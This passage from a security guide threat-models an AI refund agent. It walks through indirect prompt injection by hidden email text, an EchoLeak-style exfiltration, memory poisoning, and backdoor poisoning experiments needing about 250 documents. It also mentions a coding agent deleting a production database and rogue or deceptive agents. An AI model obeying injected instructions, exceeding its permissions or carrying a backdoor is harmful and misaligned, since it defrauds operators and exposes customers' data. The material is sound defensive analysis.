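| 6 | The agent program saves the note about inspections | From one conversation into later ones |

An engineer who draws the diagram in the usual way will probably mark the boundaries at steps 1 and 5, where data enter or leave the company. The other three boundaries are easier to miss because those steps happen on the retailer's own machines. Nobody exceeds their permissions either, since anyone is allowed to send an email and the agent is allowed to read it and issue refunds.

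Security engineers call the problem at step 4 a confused deputy. *Agentic AI* (2025), a guide from the software security non-profit OWASP, uses the term for an agent that has more privileges than the user and acts on the user's behalf without authorisation. The guide also describes a scenario much like step 6, in which an attacker puts false refund policies into the shared memory of a customer service system and other agents then rely on them.

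Attackers can steal data in the same way. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) describes a variant of EchoLeak, an exploit against Microsoft's Copilot assistant. An email with hidden instructions sits in a thread until the user asks Copilot for a summary. Copilot then sends out the earlier messages and attachments. The user doesn't have to click anything, and Copilot acts with the user's permissions.

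### Why the model obeys the email

A language model receives its input, the prompt, as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The agent program builds the prompt by joining the retailer's instructions, tool descriptions, notes from memory, and the email. The model then generates a reply based on the whole sequence. Its developers have trained it to follow instructions, and a sentence in the email can look just like an instruction.

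This is prompt injection. It is direct when the attacker types the instruction to the model, and indirect when the instruction arrives through a document, a web page or a tool's output, as it does here. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* traces the weakness to the model receiving commands and data in a single stream of tokens, with no reliable way to mark which are which.

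Databases once had a similar problem, when a customer could type part of a database command into a web form. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the customer's text separately, so that the database never runs the text. Language models have no equivalent. The agent program can label the email as untrusted, and developers can train a model not to follow instructions in labelled text, but the label is more text in the same sequence. The model may still follow those instructions, and how often it does depends on the model and the attack.

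### Where the diagram strains

In a data-flow diagram, the arrow from the mailbox to the agent program looks the same whether the agent uses an email as information or follows it as instructions. These diagrams have only one kind of arrow, which is enough for most software because the program's code determines what the data can do.

The agent is also hard to draw. *Taking Maestro in Stride*, by a consultant at the security firm Bishop Fox, points out that an agent can be a process, a data store, a data flow and an actor all at once. The refund agent runs code, holds notes, carries text from emails to tools, and makes decisions that a member of staff used to make.

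A team that draws the agent as a process in STRIDE per element still considers all six threat categories, because the method applies all six to every process. The team is more likely to put the trust boundary in the wrong place. The agent is partly an external entity, because a stranger's email can redirect it, but the team will naturally draw it inside the boundary, next to the team's other programs.

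### Microsoft's three causes

In 2026, Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* gave three reasons why threat modelling has to change:

- Nondeterminism: the same input can produce different outputs, so a team has to consider a range of behaviour, including rare but severe failures.
- Instruction-following: developers optimise models to be helpful and compliant, which makes them easy to manipulate when instructions and data arrive together.
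- Expansion through tools and memory: an agent can act on other systems and keep information, so a failure can spread quickly.

Instruction-following is the property that ordinary software lacks. Human support staff are also unpredictable, and any program with a refund tool and too many permissions is dangerous. Nondeterminism mainly makes testing harder. If the headphones email produces a refund in 2% of attempts, a tester who tries it ten times has about an 82% chance of seeing no refund (0.98^10).

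Microsoft also calls the prompt assembly pipeline a "first-class security boundary". The pipeline is the part of the agent program that finds, converts, joins and stores text for the model. Before joining the pieces, the program can distinguish the retailer's text from a stranger's, but the model receives them as a single text. Assembly is therefore the last stage before the model where ordinary code can treat the pieces differently, for example by removing hidden text or leaving out notes that originated in an email.

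That boundary is unreliable, though, because any text the program lets through can still act as an instruction. The boundary between the agent program and the refund tool is firmer, because code there can check a request against the retailer's records regardless of how the model interpreted the text. Microsoft recommends defences at both. Before the model, a team should separate and mark untrusted content. After the model, it should limit the agent's permissions, restrict which outside services the agent can call, check its outputs, and require a person's approval for risky or irreversible actions. Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling* acknowledges drawbacks that include slower responses, a more complicated system and the labour of reviewing logs and approvals.

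Microsoft overstates the difference between traditional and AI threat modelling. It says that traditional threat modelling assumes teams can remove risks completely, whereas AI threat modelling limits the blast radius, which is how much harm can follow once one component has failed. But Shostack's third question never required a complete fix.

### Does scale refute impact times likelihood?

Microsoft recommends prioritising risks by impact and using likelihood to shape the response. People can deal with rare, severe failures case by case, while frequent ones need automated controls. Many teams instead rank risks by multiplying impact by likelihood, which Microsoft says doesn't work at massive scale because a one-in-a-million event may happen thousands of times a day.

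The arithmetic is right. For a service with 2 billion interactions a day:

2,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 2,000 failures a day

But this is no argument against multiplying. If each failure costs £50, the expected loss is £100,000 a day, and a team that multiplies correctly will treat it as urgent. The mistake is to use the likelihood per interaction as though it were the likelihood per day:

expected daily loss = cost of a failure × probability per interaction × interactions per day

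Suppose the retailer receives 3,000 emails a day. At the same failure rate, it would have about one failure a year and lose about £50. Ranking by impact alone would give this failure the same priority at both companies, which would be wrong for the retailer.

Multiplying a failure's rate by its harm can mislead in two ways. First, a rate measured on ordinary emails is a poor guide to how often an agent will fail when someone is trying to make it fail. If an injected email obtains a refund once in a thousand attempts, an attacker who sends it a thousand times has about a 63% chance of getting at least one refund (1 − 0.999^1000), and can then reuse whatever worked. Second, an average is of little use when one failure could bankrupt the company, because days without failures can't make up for that loss.

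Microsoft's rule makes sense for failures that are catastrophic or irreversible, or whose likelihood nobody can estimate. For £80 refunds, the retailer should still multiply, using a daily rate that allows for attackers. The advice about responses is useful in either case. The retailer could set automatic limits on small refunds and send the few large ones to a person.

### MAESTRO's seven layers

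In *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, Huang (2025) proposed MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome), a method that divides a system into seven layers and lists threats for each. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, published the framework in February 2025.

| Layer | At the retailer | Example threat |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | The model from the hub | A backdoor in the model |
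| 2. Data operations | Ticket archive, order database, memory | False data in a store |
| 3. Agent frameworks | The agent program's libraries | Malicious code in a library |
| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | The machines and containers that run the agent | A compromised container image |
| 5. Evaluation and observability | Tests, logs and monitoring | Customers' addresses exposed in logs |
| 6. Security and compliance | Controls across all the other layers, including any AI that looks for fraud | Refund requests worded to evade the fraud detector |
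| 7. Agent ecosystem | Customers, the refund tool and outside services | An attacker changes the agent's goal |

The team assigns the system's components to the layers, works through the list of threats for each layer, and then looks for threats that cross layers. After that, it rates the threats, plans defences and monitors the running system.

In Huang's cross-layer example, an attacker breaks into the container infrastructure (layer 4) and reaches a running agent. From there they put malicious data into the agent's data store (layer 2), which poisons the next update of the model (layer 1). At the retailer, the attacker would add false tickets to the archive, and the next round of fine-tuning would train the model on them. The existing diagram shows the path from archive to training job to model store, but not the container. The layers include the container infrastructure but don't show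 which store feeds which process, so a team could use them to check what its diagram has missed.

The layers overlap considerably. Denial of service appears in four of them, and data poisoning in the lowest two. Bishop Fox treats an agent with excessive permissions as a layer 6 problem in one example and a layer 4 problem in another. None of the seven lists includes prompt injection by name, so an analyst would have to recognise it under entries such as "agent goal manipulation" in layer 7. Huang mentions prompt injection only later, as a threat to conversational agents with few constraints.

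### OWASP's two lists

The *Agentic AI* guide has the longer of OWASP's threat lists. Version 1.1, from December 2025, covers 17 threats, which an analyst identifies by answering six questions.

| Question | Threats to consider if the answer is yes |
|---|---|
| Does the agent decide its own steps? | Manipulated goals; misaligned or deceptive behaviour; untraceable actions |
| Does it rely on stored memory? | Memory poisoning; false statements that spread and reinforce themselves |
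| Does it act through tools? | Tool misuse; privilege compromise; resource overload; unexpected code execution; abuse of agent protocols; supply chain compromise |
| Does it rely on authentication? | Stolen or faked identities |
| Does it need people? | Overwhelmed reviewers; manipulated users |
| Do several agents interact? | Poisoned messages; rogue agents; attacks that exploit delegation |

The refund agent works alone, so the retailer can put the last row aside and start with the other 14.

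Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, introduced a shorter list the same month. The codes are OWASP's:

- ASI01, agent goal hijack: an attacker's text changes what the agent is trying to do.
- ASI02, tool misuse: the agent uses a legitimate tool harmfully.
- ASI03, identity and privilege abuse: the agent has or inherits more authority than it should.
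- ASI04, agentic supply chain vulnerabilities: an outside tool, model or prompt changes the agent's behaviour.
- ASI05, unexpected code execution: the agent writes or runs unsafe code.
- ASI06, memory and context poisoning: false information steers later decisions.
- ASI07, insecure inter-agent communication: someone forges or alters messages between agents.
- ASI08, cascading failures: an error in one agent sets off harmful actions by others.
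- ASI09, human-agent trust exploitation: people approve something because the agent sounds sure.
- ASI10, rogue agents: an agent departs from its purpose and acts on its own.

A single attack can involve several entries. In one of Sotiropoulos's examples, an attacker has poisoned the memory of an assistant that checks supplier payments (ASI06). The assistant reports that a fraudulent payment meets the company's policy, and a finance employee approves it (ASI09). The attack passes from stored data through the agent to a person, so an analyst who looked only at the memory might not see how the attack leads to the payment.

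Help Net Security reports that OWASP's *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01* links prompt injection to six of the ten categories. The retailer should therefore not treat the ten as separate problems with separate fixes.

The boundaries between categories are loose even within OWASP. Its two lists both cite an incident in which Replit's coding agent deleted a production database, but the Top 10 announcement puts it under rogue agents and the longer guide puts it under supply chain attacks. An incident with Amazon's coding assistant is classified as tool misuse in the announcement and as a supply chain attack in the guide. The lists are good for suggesting what might go wrong, but a count of threats per category would mean little.

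### Two quick tests

A team that wants an answer sooner can check which capabilities the agent combines. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns that an attacker may be able to steal data from an agent that has all three of these:

- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content;
- the ability to communicate externally.

The refund agent has all three, since it can look up orders, read strangers' emails and send replies. An attacker could inject an instruction to email one customer's address to another. If the team removes any one of the three, attackers can no longer steal data this way.

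Meta's Agents Rule of Two uses the test to set a limit. According to Help Net Security, an agent may have any two of the properties without human approval, but needs that approval if it has all three. The retailer could apply the rule by having staff approve each reply and refund before the agent sends it.

Both tests are quick because they ignore a lot. Willison's is about data theft, and the headphones attack steals no data. An agent with a refund tool but no access to private data and no way to send messages could still pay the attacker. The retailer should therefore count any action with an outside effect, including a payment, as external communication. Neither test covers an agent that does damage without an attacker, as Replit's did.

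Shared memory can also let an unsafe design pass the tests. Suppose the retailer splits the agent into a morning session that reads email but can't look up orders or send anything, and an afternoon session that looks up orders and sends replies but can't read email. Each session passes on its own, but if they share a memory, the morning session can save an attacker's instruction as a note and the afternoon session can follow it. The team has to count together the capabilities of everything that uses the same memory.

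Human approval also has limits. OWASP lists overwhelmed reviewers as a separate threat, because an attacker can flood them with requests until they stop looking closely. If the agent proposes 300 refunds a day and one employee reviews them over eight hours, the employee has 96 seconds for each refund. The reviewer may also rely on the agent's summary of the email, which the injected text could have shaped.

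### Do agents need a new method?

Huang argues that STRIDE is a good starting point but is too narrow to cover data poisoning, other attacks on machine learning, unpredictable autonomous behaviour and interactions between agents. His objection about poisoning is the weakest, because STRIDE did flag tampering with the ticket archive. His objection about autonomy is stronger, because an agent may pursue the wrong goal with permissions it legitimately holds, and none of STRIDE's six categories clearly covers that.

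In *Threat Modeling AI Systems*, Novack, writing for Shostack's company, criticises both the people who think there is nothing new in AI security and those who think everything has to change. Training data, probabilistic outputs and emergent behaviour create new hazards, but much of the work is applying existing practice to data science. Since lists of threats go out of date quickly, he would rather teach security staff how models work so that they can identify threats themselves.

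Bishop Fox recommends using both methods, STRIDE for a broad view and MAESTRO for detail. Its example is an agent that books flights. When the agent only looks up travel profiles and approved suppliers in an internal database, the threats are nearly the same as for an ordinary program, and STRIDE is enough. Once the agent can also buy tickets from outside companies, Bishop Fox uses MAESTRO and finds threats such as an airline's reply containing an instruction to skip the approval step.

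Several of the other threats in that second analysis, such as stolen access keys and a compromised library, are familiar ones that a STRIDE analysis might also have found if the diagram had included those parts. Bishop Fox also gives the agent permission to change the approval database, and describes the result both as a MAESTRO layer 4 issue and as tampering under STRIDE. The example shows how a team could combine the methods, but it doesn't measure what either would miss.

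OWASP is closer to classical threat modelling than Huang's criticisms suggest. It says teams must expand STRIDE or map it to AI vulnerabilities, and it describes MAESTRO as an extension of STRIDE. Its own guide follows neither, partly because a methodology can put newcomers off. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), who report on a workshop of 30 experts in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, also want to extend classical practice. One instruction can set off a long chain of tool calls, and each step makes it harder to tell who or what was responsible. They suggest systems with very many agents may be too complicated for people to analyse without help from AI.

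All of this is expert judgement, and some of it comes from sources with a commercial interest. Huang runs an AI training and consulting company, Novack was announcing a paid course, and Bishop Fox sells threat modelling.

### The refund agent, redrawn

Bishop Fox reports that some organisations treat their own agents as insider threats from the start. The retailer can do this with an ordinary diagram by drawing a trust boundary around the agent program, the model and the memory, and treating every request that crosses it as untrusted. It can also give the agent its own account, which can request refunds but not approve them.

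The refund tool now makes its own checks. It pays only if the warehouse has scanned the returned item, the amount is no more than the customer paid, and the order has no earlier refund. It can send money only to the card that paid for the order. The white text may still mislead the model into requesting £80, but the tool will refuse because the warehouse has not scanned a return.

STRIDE gives the agent all six letters:

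| Letter | Threat to the refund agent | Response |
|---|---|---|
| S | Someone steals the agent's credentials and calls the refund tool directly | Short-lived credentials; the tool's checks apply to every caller |
| T | An email plants a false note in the memory | Record where each note came from; keep notes from emails out of other customers' conversations |
| R | Nobody can tell whether an employee or the agent asked for a refund | Log the email, the prompt and the tool call under the agent's own account |
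| I | The agent sends one customer's order details to another | Require the customer to log in, and let the agent retrieve only that customer's orders |
| D | Someone sends thousands of long emails and uses up the agent's computing budget | Limits for each sender and for the day |
| E | An email's author gains the agent's power to obtain refunds | The refund tool checks the retailer's records, not the agent's account of them |

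Every response in the table is ordinary security engineering. The same six STRIDE categories would have applied to the agent in the first diagram, but that diagram put the agent and the refund tool on the same side of the trust boundary, so the team had little reason to question what passed between them. The team could have described the attack using STRIDE, but they needed to know about prompt injection to draw the boundary in the right place, and they could not have learned that from STRIDE.

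The redrawing doesn't deal with every mistake the agent can make within its permissions. Suppose the retailer also lets it offer up to £20 as an apology for a late or damaged parcel. The refund tool can check the delivery date but not whether the box was crushed, so the agent has to decide, and a dishonest email can influence its decision. Limiting these payments to £500 a day caps the loss from both attacks and honest errors. A lower limit would put less money at risk but leave staff with more complaints to handle.

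## Official guidance: threat modelling at each stage of development

Governments and standards bodies have published what they expect of organisations that build or run AI systems. A team that had worked through the retailer's diagrams would recognise most of the threats in this guidance. The advice on which records to keep and when to repeat the threat modelling would be less familiar.

### Who has to follow the guidance

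The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) has 13 principles, from staff training at the start to the disposal of old models at the end. The code is voluntary, so its requirements (marked "shall") and recommendations (marked "should") apply only to organisations that have chosen to follow it. The government based the code on guidelines that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in November 2023 and 19 international partners endorsed. Those guidelines already placed threat modelling in the design stage.

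The government also meant the code as a draft for an international standard. That standard is the European Telecommunications Standards Institute's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), and most of its provisions match the code's nearly word for word. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and to withdraw any conflicting standards, but this duty doesn't extend to companies. Estonia's catalogue entry for the standard lists "None" under directives or regulations, so a company that meets the standard hasn't necessarily met a legal requirement.

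The law may still apply to the system. ETSI notes that a developer can count as a "provider" under the EU's AI Act, and that anyone handling personal data can have data protection duties. The retailer's support tickets contain personal data. A contract can also make advice binding. NIST's *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) suggests that a buyer and its suppliers agree who is responsible for each practice and how each party will attest that it has done its part.

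The ETSI standard assigns duties by role. A developer creates or adapts a model, a system operator runs it, and a data custodian controls the permissions and integrity of the data. The retailer has all three roles because it fine-tunes a model on its own tickets and then runs it. The model hub may have none of them. The UK government says organisations that only offer or sell models, without developing or deploying them, are unlikely to be covered by the code. The retailer therefore has to check the downloaded model. Under the ETSI standard, it must assess the model's AI-specific risks and re-run evaluations rather than rely on the scores on the hub's page. If the model is poorly documented, the retailer must also justify in writing why it chose that model.

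NIST wrote its profile to supplement its general framework for secure software development, and calls the profile a starting point rather than a checklist. The profile covers sourcing data; designing, training, fine-tuning and evaluating a model; and building the model into other software. It leaves out deployment and operation, the stages when the refund agent reads strangers' emails.

NIST's later work may fill that gap, but much of it is unfinished:

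- Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, published a preliminary draft that covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI.
- NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* is a project to adapt the institute's general catalogue of security controls to five uses of AI, two of which involve agents. NIST renamed it in October 2026, after an executive order told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The project page then offered a concept paper and an outline for predictive AI, and no finished overlay. In that outline, NIST (2026) also plans a separate volume of controls for AI developers.
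- In December 2025 NIST released a draft update of the general framework, with new practices for continuous improvement and for reliable updates.
- MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports plans to revise NIST's advice on responding to incidents and to examine what teams should log about a model's life.

Microsoft has also extended its Security Development Lifecycle, a set of practices that its own engineers follow and other companies may copy. It lists six areas, and promised detailed guidance on each later: threat modelling for AI, observability, memory protection, agent identity and permissions, model publishing, and safe shutdown. It also wants teams to protect training data and model weights as carefully as source code. In its example, an attacker poisons a model that checks people's identity so that it accepts a picture of a raccoon with a monocle. The attacker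 can then use the picture to get into any account, however well the company protects its passwords.

### What expert agreement is worth

The UK government consulted on its code between May and August 2024. Among respondents, 80% endorsed the plan for a code and a standard, and support for individual principles ranged from 83% to 90%. These figures measure approval, not whether organisations that follow the code suffer fewer or less harmful attacks.

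The consultation improved the text. Afterwards, the UK government added the principle on disposing of data and models, and added data custodians to the list of roles. Expert review is good at catching a missing stage or responsible person. A missing stage is easier to spot than a measure that doesn't work, which takes an experiment to find.

Agreement between the documents is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they are not independent. ETSI based its standard on the UK code, which was based on the 2023 guidelines, and the new NIST overlays will draw on the 2024 profile. ETSI refers readers to a companion specification for assessing conformity, but such an assessment would show whether an organisation follows the standard, not whether the standard reduces harm. NIST claims only that its practices "should help" to reduce the number of vulnerabilities. Two organisations can also follow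 the UK code and end up with different defences. The UK government's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* offers example solutions and accepts that others may also be adequate.

So the retailer has good reason to consider each measure but much less reason to believe it will work. It should also read the details critically. ETSI recommends that threat modelling address attacks "such as data poisoning, model inversion, and membership inference". These examples omit prompt injection, although the standard's introduction names it as a risk that distinguishes AI from traditional software. A team that treated the three examples as a complete list would miss the headphones email. NIST's examples for the same task are broader and include unwanted content in a model's inputs, theft of its weights and badly configured data pipelines.

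### What to do at each stage

The documents contain many provisions but few instructions for drawing a diagram. In the table below, the records come from the sources in the last column, except in rows marked as inferred. The diagram elements and the questions are mostly inferred from the retailer's case, but the diagram for operation follows Microsoft.

| Stage | Add to the diagram | Question to ask | Record to keep | Source of the record |
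|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | The planned model and every system it would touch | Does this job need a model, and what is the least it must be able to do? | The problem to solve, the security risks and the planned responses | ETSI |
| Data collection | Each outside source, and whoever labels the data, behind a trust boundary | Who can put something into this data? | Where public data came from and when; which data have no known origin | ETSI and NIST |
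| Training | The supplier of the base model, the training job and the model store | Who could change the data, the code or the weights? | The whole training process, with the libraries and pipelines it used | NIST |
| Evaluation | The test data, as a separate data store | Could whoever poisoned the training data also reach the test data? | Test results, problems found and recommended fixes | NIST |
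| Release | The path from the model store to the running service | How does the service know that this is the file the team tested? | Hashes or signatures; the reason for choosing this model | ETSI and NIST |
| Operation | Prompt construction, memory, tools, outside data and points where a person approves | What could a stranger's text make the system do? | Prompts, tool calls and outputs; every change to the system prompt | Microsoft and ETSI |
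| Retirement | Backups, copies, and anyone who has received the model or data | Who still holds a copy, and what could they learn from it? | What the team deleted, when, and who confirmed it | Inferred |

At the requirements stage, developers must manage the risk of functions that a product doesn't need under the ETSI standard. Its example is a model that handles several kinds of input in a system that uses only one. The retailer's downloaded model might read photographs as well as text. If the support service needs only text, the team should disable photo input, because a picture of a damaged parcel could contain written instructions to the model.

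For data collection, the standard requires the team to check its data when it designs the model, and again whenever it revises the model in response to user feedback. The retailer therefore can't check its ticket archive once and then keep adding unchecked tickets. It also has to tell customers if it uses their data for retraining. That seems right for privacy, though it also lets attackers learn that they can get data into the training set by opening a ticket.

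ETSI's provision on permissions would have changed the retailer's design the most. It requires that an AI system have only the permissions on other systems that its function needs, and that somebody assess the risk of those permissions. The first version of the refund agent would have failed this requirement because it used the support staff's account to save time. NIST similarly suggests checking during risk modelling that no model makes significant security decisions without a person involved.

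NIST also recommends deciding in advance when to stop using a model and when to go back to an earlier version. For the retailer, one criterion might be any refund with no matching return at the warehouse. Stopping is only practical if the business can carry on without the model, so NIST suggests preparing other ways to do the work. The retailer would need staff who can answer the mailbox by hand and have done so recently.

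At retirement, the ETSI standard requires secure deletion of the relevant data and configuration details, with the data custodian involved. It also applies when an organisation transfers a model to someone else. A retailer that sold its fine-tuned model might also be selling data from old tickets retained in the model. The standard does not specifically require a record of the deletion, although its general audit trail requirement could cover one. The team should close the agent's account at the same time, because a thief could use a forgotten account that still has permission to request refunds.

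### When to reopen a threat model

ETSI defines threat modelling as a process for the design and development phases, but also requires it whenever a team adds or updates a setting "at any stage of the AI lifecycle". The requirement suits AI systems better than the definition does, because they change a good deal after release. Six kinds of change should make a team reopen its threat model. Some are stated directly in a source, and others are inferred from instructions to do something similar, such as testing again.

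| Change | Nearest instruction | Is reopening sourced or inferred? |
|---|---|---|
| New data source | NIST: test the model again | Inferred |
| New base model | ETSI: assess outside components, and treat a major update as a new version. NIST: consider updating the risk model for new versions | Sourced, as a suggestion |
| Retraining | NIST: test again, and consider updating the risk model for new versions | Sourced, as a suggestion |
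| Changed prompt | ETSI: address the risks of any new or updated setting | Sourced, as a requirement, if a prompt counts as a setting |
| New tool or permission | ETSI: assess the risk of permissions on other systems | Sourced for the permission, inferred for the rest |
| New memory | Microsoft: include memory access when mapping the system | Inferred |

A prompt probably counts as a setting, because another ETSI provision, on audit logs, refers to "system prompts or other model configuration". Read literally, this means the retailer has to revisit its threat model every time someone rewords an instruction. A team that edits its prompts several times a week would soon stop reviewing the threat model properly.

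It helps to separate changes that alter the diagram from those that don't. Giving the agent a memory adds one data store and two data flows, one for writing notes and one for reading them. Under STRIDE per element, that makes nine new candidate threats to examine, three for each element, and the team doesn't need to re-examine the rest. The same method works for a new tool or data source, which may also add an external entity.

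Prompt changes, like retraining, usually leave the diagram unchanged, so the team has to revisit its answers instead. Suppose someone adds the sentence "If a customer sounds upset, offer the apology payment straight away." This adds no element, flow or permission, but the agent, which used to weigh the customer's story before offering £20, now offers it to anyone who sounds upset. The daily cap of £500 still holds, but the team's estimate of how often dishonest customers will collect is out of date. The team can catch this in the change log that ETSI recommends, if whoever edits the prompt has to note which responses in the threat model depend on the old wording.

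A company that rents a model over the internet may find that the supplier has replaced it overnight. ETSI recommends that developers help operators evaluate such changes, for example by offering early access or keeping numbered versions available. If the retailer ever rents its model, it should request a fixed version by number, so that it decides when to move to the next one and can put that change through the same review.

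### Signing a model

For the release stage, the question in the table is how the service can check that it is loading the file the team tested. A cryptographic hash is part of the answer. It is a short string calculated from a file, and changing even one bit of the file changes it. In practice, nobody can construct a second file with the same hash.

A hash has a weakness if it sits beside the file. An attacker who can replace the model can replace the published hash too. A digital signature deals with this by using a pair of keys, a private one that the producer keeps secret and a public one that anybody may have:

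1. The training job finishes, and the signing system calculates the hash of the model artefact. If the artefact has several files, the system lists the hash of each and then calculates the hash of the list.
2. The system uses the private key to produce a signature for that hash.
3. The team stores the signature with the artefact.
4. Before loading the model, the inference service calculates the hash again from the files it has received.
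5. The service uses the public key to check that the signature matches this hash, and refuses to load the model if it doesn't.

In plain notation:

s = Sign(private key, H(model))

load the model only if Verify(public key, H(received files), s) is true

H is the hash function and s is the signature. The check is reliable only if the service's copy of the public key arrives by a route that the attacker can't alter.

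ETSI requires developers to publish hashes for shared model components so that others can verify the components' authenticity. A hash alone verifies authenticity only if users get it from somewhere the attacker can't change. NIST recommends hashes or signatures for a released model, and signatures for later changes to it. The retailer should use signatures, since they add little work once the pipeline automates signing.

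### Build provenance and bills of materials

A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed the file, but says nothing about how the file came to exist. An employee could train a model on a laptop and sign it, as could a thief with the key. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, or SLSA, is a set of rules for recording how a build platform produced a file. Applied to the retailer's training job, it would work like this:

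1. The build platform starts the training job from a known version of the training code.
2. It notes the inputs, such as the hashes of the base model and of the exported tickets.
3. When the job ends, the platform writes a statement that links the hash of the new model to the code, the inputs and the platform's own identity.
4. The platform signs the statement with a key that the training job can't reach.
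5. Before release, a checker compares the statement with what the retailer expects: this repository, this platform and these inputs.

SLSA grades builds by how hard their provenance statements are to forge. At the first build level, a provenance statement exists. At the second, a hosted platform produces and signs it. At the third, the platform also isolates builds from each other and keeps the signing key away from the steps developers control. A model signed with the retailer's stolen model-signing key would pass the signature check but would have no provenance statement from the platform.

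The scheme suits ordinary programs better than models. A developer can sometimes rebuild a program from the same source and get an identical file, but repeating a training run often gives slightly different weights, so nobody can confirm the statement that way. NIST acknowledges that there are limits to fully tracking the data collection, processing and training behind a model's weights, and advises organisations to document what their secure practices don't cover.

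A bill of materials lists what a product contains. For ordinary software, it names the libraries and their versions. An AI bill of materials adds the base model, the datasets and the training software, preferably with the hash and supplier of each. The pipeline creates the list when it builds the model, attaches it to the artefact by hash, and signs it. If the hub later announces that version 3 of a model contains a backdoor, the retailer can search its lists for every model it fine-tuned from version 3, rather than rely on someone's memory. The list can only include what people know and record, and the retailer may never learn what data the base model's developer used.

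NIST gives SLSA and software bills of materials as examples of ways to share provenance. ETSI requires an asset inventory and secure supply chain processes, but does not explicitly require a bill of materials.

### A signed model can still be poisoned

Suppose a customer opens a series of support tickets designed to give the model a backdoor. The retailer exports the tickets, and the approved platform trains the model on them with the approved code. The platform correctly records the hash of the export, which includes the malicious tickets, and signs the model. The inference service then checks the signature and loads the model. The retailer is now running a poisoned model, even though every check worked as intended.

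| What happens | Signature | Build provenance | Bill of materials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone replaces the file in the model store | Check fails | Check fails, because the hash is different | Of little use |
| Someone steals the model-signing key and signs a model trained elsewhere | Check passes | Check fails, because the platform has no record of the build | Of little use |
| The hub announces a backdoor in a base model | Check passes | Check passes | Shows which models the retailer has to withdraw |
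| A customer poisons the tickets | Check passes | Check passes | Lists the ticket archive, as expected |

A signature proves who signed a model artefact and that nobody has altered it since. It doesn't detect poisoning that happened before signing, in this case through a route that the retailer deliberately keeps open. NIST's suggested priorities are consistent with this. It rates analysing data for signs of poisoning as high priority and providing hashes or signatures as medium. A team may be tempted to start with signing because it is easier to automate and gives a clear pass or fail.

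The records become useful once somebody suspects that a ticket is poisoned. ETSI accepts that people are likely to discover poisoned data only after training, "if at all". For public data, it recommends recording the source and the time of collection so that developers can check whether a reported attack affected the data they collected. The retailer can do the same with its tickets. If an investigator identifies the first bad ticket and its date, the provenance statements show which models were trained on it and which is the latest one that wasn't. The retailer can restore that older model the same day, but then has to decide how many of the later tickets it trusts enough to train on.

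## Attack experiments on data, models and prompts

The retailer can use provenance records to find out which tickets went into a model, but it takes an experiment to find out how many bad tickets would change the model's behaviour. In every attack experiment, the researchers decide what the attacker may read, write and retry. The results matter to the retailer only if its own attackers have similar access.

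### How many documents a backdoor needs

In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published what they called the largest experiments so far on poisoning during pretraining. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a language model learns from a huge collection of mostly public text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), they pretrained 72 models in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each model's training data. The documents taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and to behave normally otherwise.

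The backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made almost no difference to the attack's success.

Earlier experiments had assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. A poisoned document averaged 1,680 tokens, so for the largest model:

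250 × 1,680 = 420,000 poisoned tokens

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 = 0.00016% of the training data

| Model size | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed to reach 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million weights | 12 billion | 0.0035% | About 7,100 |
| 13 billion weights | 260 billion | 0.00016% | About 155,000 |

Suppose a team rates poisoning as likely if the attacker needs fewer than 10,000 documents, and unlikely otherwise. If it assumes the attacker must poison 0.1% of the training data, it will rate the attack as likely for the small model and unlikely for the large one. If 250 documents are enough for both, it should rate both attacks as likely. More training data may make the attack easier, because the attacker has more places to put the same 250 documents.

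Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. For a given number of poisoned examples, raising the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the result. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) summarises earlier work in which tens of poisoned examples were enough. The retailer therefore can't rely on the size of its ticket archive. If it halted training only when more than 1% of tickets looked suspicious, an archive of 100,000 could contain 1,000 bad tickets and training would still continue.

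This differs from the toy case of the return period, in which genuine tickets pulled the average back towards 30 days. A likely reason is that genuine tickets contradict a false return period, but none contains the trigger, so the model doesn't learn a different response to the trigger from them.

The 2025 experiments by Souly and colleagues did not establish whether the backdoors survive the training that normally follows pretraining, or whether more complicated behaviour needs more poisoned documents. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that producing gibberish is very different from stealing data, and that the largest model tested was much smaller than the leading models.

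The assumed attacker could also write whole training examples, including the answers. The retailer's customers write only the questions in its tickets, and staff write the replies, so a customer who wanted the model to learn a particular reply would have to get an employee to write it, perhaps many times. An employee, or an outside firm paid to write replies, would have the access the experiment assumed.

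### Can an outsider reach the training data?

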